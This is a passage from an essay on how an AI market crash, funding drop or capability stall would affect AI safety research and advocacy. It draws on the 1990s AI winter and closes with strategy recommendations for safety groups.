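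Racing ahead would not remove the hardware overhang either. A page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of AI, *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, notes that the chips used to train a model can run many copies of it afterwards. It adds that Sam Altman used the overhang argument in 2023 to defend rapid development, then rushed to build far more hardware. His change of course discredits his use of the argument, but the argument could still be right.

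Even if AI progress later caught up completely, dangerous systems would arrive no earlier than they would have without the slowdown. An overhang can therefore make a slowdown less useful, but it does net harm only if the lost practice with intermediate models outweighs what researchers learned during the slowdown.

### Research in the 1990s winter

An AI slowdown can help neglected ideas. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that in the winter after the expert-systems boom, lost faith in the dominant approaches made room for new ones. Two general conferences had dominated the field before that winter, but by the early 2010s researchers were spread over about a dozen specialized conferences on subjects such as robots, vision and neural networks.

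Rodney Brooks at MIT, for example, built robots that reacted to their surroundings without first planning from a detailed model of the world. The company he founded with his students had sold millions of robot vacuum cleaners by the early 2000s. Other researchers used artificial evolution to produce programs, or built Judea Pearl's Bayesian networks, which update probabilities as evidence comes in.

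AI research took time to become more varied, and much of the new work led nowhere. According to Senator, case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by adapting the solution to an old one, dominated the main American conference in 1990. Its popularity was partly one fashion replacing another. "Artificial life", which simulated evolving organisms, attracted a lot of interest in the early 1990s and then faded as a field. Cheaper computers and more digital data also helped statistical methods, so the winter was not the only reason they succeeded.

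Neural networks were neglected longest, remaining marginal until the 2010s even though their main training method was widely known by 1986. Researchers continued the work in psychology and engineering departments, and in Toronto, where Geoffrey Hinton had moved from Carnegie Mellon. From 2004, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research funded a small network of researchers around Hinton. In 2009, Hinton and two graduate students matched in months a speech system that Microsoft had worked on for more than a decade. The quiet years helped because funders kept providing modest sums for a long time.

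AI research today is again concentrated on one approach. Senator counted the papers at the main American conference with "large language model" or its abbreviation in the title, and found one in 2022 and 264 in 2025. If language models stalled, safety researchers would have good reason to return to systems whose reasoning people can follow. Pearl's networks, for instance, could trace a conclusion back through meaningful relationships, which today's models can't do reliably.

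### How four kinds of safety work would fare

Safety projects differ in what they need most.

| What the work needs | Funding falls, models keep improving | Models stall, spending holds up | AI winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the strongest models | More urgent, but companies may have less time to help | Easier to keep up with new models | Little new to test |
| Large amounts of compute | Cheaper chips offset smaller grants | Chips stay expensive | Very cheap chips, but few people to use them |
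| Long periods of study | Same deadline, less secure pay | Gains the most | More time, but few salaries |
| Political attention | Could rise or fall | Probably fades | Mostly gone |

METR's investigation of AI-driven research at Anthropic needed the company's cooperation, and so did Redwood Research's work on OpenAI's hacking incident. An outside group that loses this kind of access can't make up for it with money. A developer in financial trouble might see an evaluator as an expense, or as a source of bad news just before it asks investors for cash.

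Compute matters more as AI agents take over experiments. Carlsmith expects automated alignment research to help a lot, because human researchers are too scarce and slow. After a crash, a small safety group with cheap chips might do work that now takes a large team. Data centres built to train AI are often far from cities because land and power are cheaper there, which makes them unattractive for many businesses but suitable for experiments. The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for the AI Bubble* describes a proposal by Asad Ramzanali, who works on technology policy, for federally funded research centres to buy bankrupt data centres and offer public access to computing.

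AI agents are most reliable when a computer can check their results, and a computer can rarely check whether a research question is worth asking. Agents therefore help most with short, measurable projects, while people do the slow work of finding out which problems matter. If AI capabilities advanced more slowly, researchers would have more time for that work, but it would also depend on people for longer.

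Political work has less predictable results, and the people who do it disagree about whether a crash would help.

### Would a winter be good for safety?

Erich Grunewald wrote in 2023 that an AI winter was unlikely, and that one would probably end Grunewald's own job in AI governance but still be a relief, because humanity seemed completely unprepared for AI that transforms the world. That is a good reason to welcome a stall in AI progress, but it doesn't apply to a fall in investment alone, which is how Grunewald defined a winter.

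Remmelt Ellen argues in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* (Ellen, 2025) that a crash would be an opportunity for safety advocates because it would distract AI executives, turn journalists against them and make restrictions easier to win. He thinks advocates are badly placed to use it because many have tied themselves to the companies and government institutes. The forum post *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* suggests using the lull in lobbying to pass controls on large models, and its discussion also proposes requiring approval before release.

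Crashes do produce laws, but usually about whatever lost people money. After the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act on company accounts in July 2002. An AI crash would more likely lead to rules on hidden debt and circular deals than to rules on testing models. A government facing a recession might also hesitate to restrict one of the few industries still investing. Ellen's case is stronger if the crash follows an accident, because the public would connect the companies' losses with dangerous models.

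Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, fears the opposite effect in *Bubble Politics*. He expects AI progress to survive a market correction, but thinks policymakers would see the correction as proof that the experts had exaggerated. He advises people who relied on bold forecasts to keep quiet for a while and return when the conversation resumes. Ord likewise worries that the field will lose credibility if 2027 passes quietly, because many outlets reported the *AI 2027* scenario as a firm prediction.

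Leicht is probably right about forecasts, but his advice to keep quiet is worse now than when he gave it in 2025. Advocates then relied mostly on predictions. They can now point to incidents that companies have admitted, which would still be evidence if Nvidia's shares fell. If advocates kept quiet, people who think the danger has passed would also set the budgets and testing rules.

Companies short of cash might also cut corners on safety. Suppose a developer earns $17 billion a quarter and a new model would raise that by 10%. Delaying the release by six weeks for more safety work would cost it about $800 million in revenue. Anthropic, with well over $100 billion in cash and credit, can afford that, but a company about to miss a debt payment might not. Senator warns that a disaster caused by hasty deployment would bring overly broad regulation and dry up research funding. A crash without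 a capability slowdown could therefore make models more dangerous and reduce the number of safety researchers, so on balance it would probably be bad for safety.

### What to do now, and what can wait

Some steps make sense whichever downturn comes, and cost little if none does:

- Agree with AI companies now on access to their models, including what happens if they cut costs.
- Describe risks with ranges of dates and with incidents that have already happened. Ord suggests telling people that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040.
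- Publish tests and code in a form that strangers can use. Many expert systems died when the one person who understood them left.
- Draft bills before a crisis, so that lawmakers have something better than a hurried ban to vote on.
- Give a few people small, steady grants for unfashionable ideas.

Other steps depend on what slows down. If only share prices fall, research plans should stay the same, but groups should stop making hires that depend on donations they haven't received. If funding falls while models keep improving, safety groups should protect the people who work directly with the strongest models, buy cheap compute and put off new five-year projects. They should also recruit engineers whom AI companies have laid off, as a reply to the same LessWrong post suggests.

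If the models stall for a year or two, researchers can safely shift towards doctorates, new fields and basic theory. Forethought also suggests building up safety research in China and supporting politicians early in their careers, both of which take many years to produce results. A small team should still keep tests ready in case the models suddenly improve, especially if companies are still buying chips.

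In a full winter, the field should try to keep a core of experienced people employed, if necessary by calling their work something else. AI researchers did this in the 1990s by calling their work machine learning. Donors could support 100 people at $150,000 each for $15 million a year, less than half of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave out in its 2025 round.
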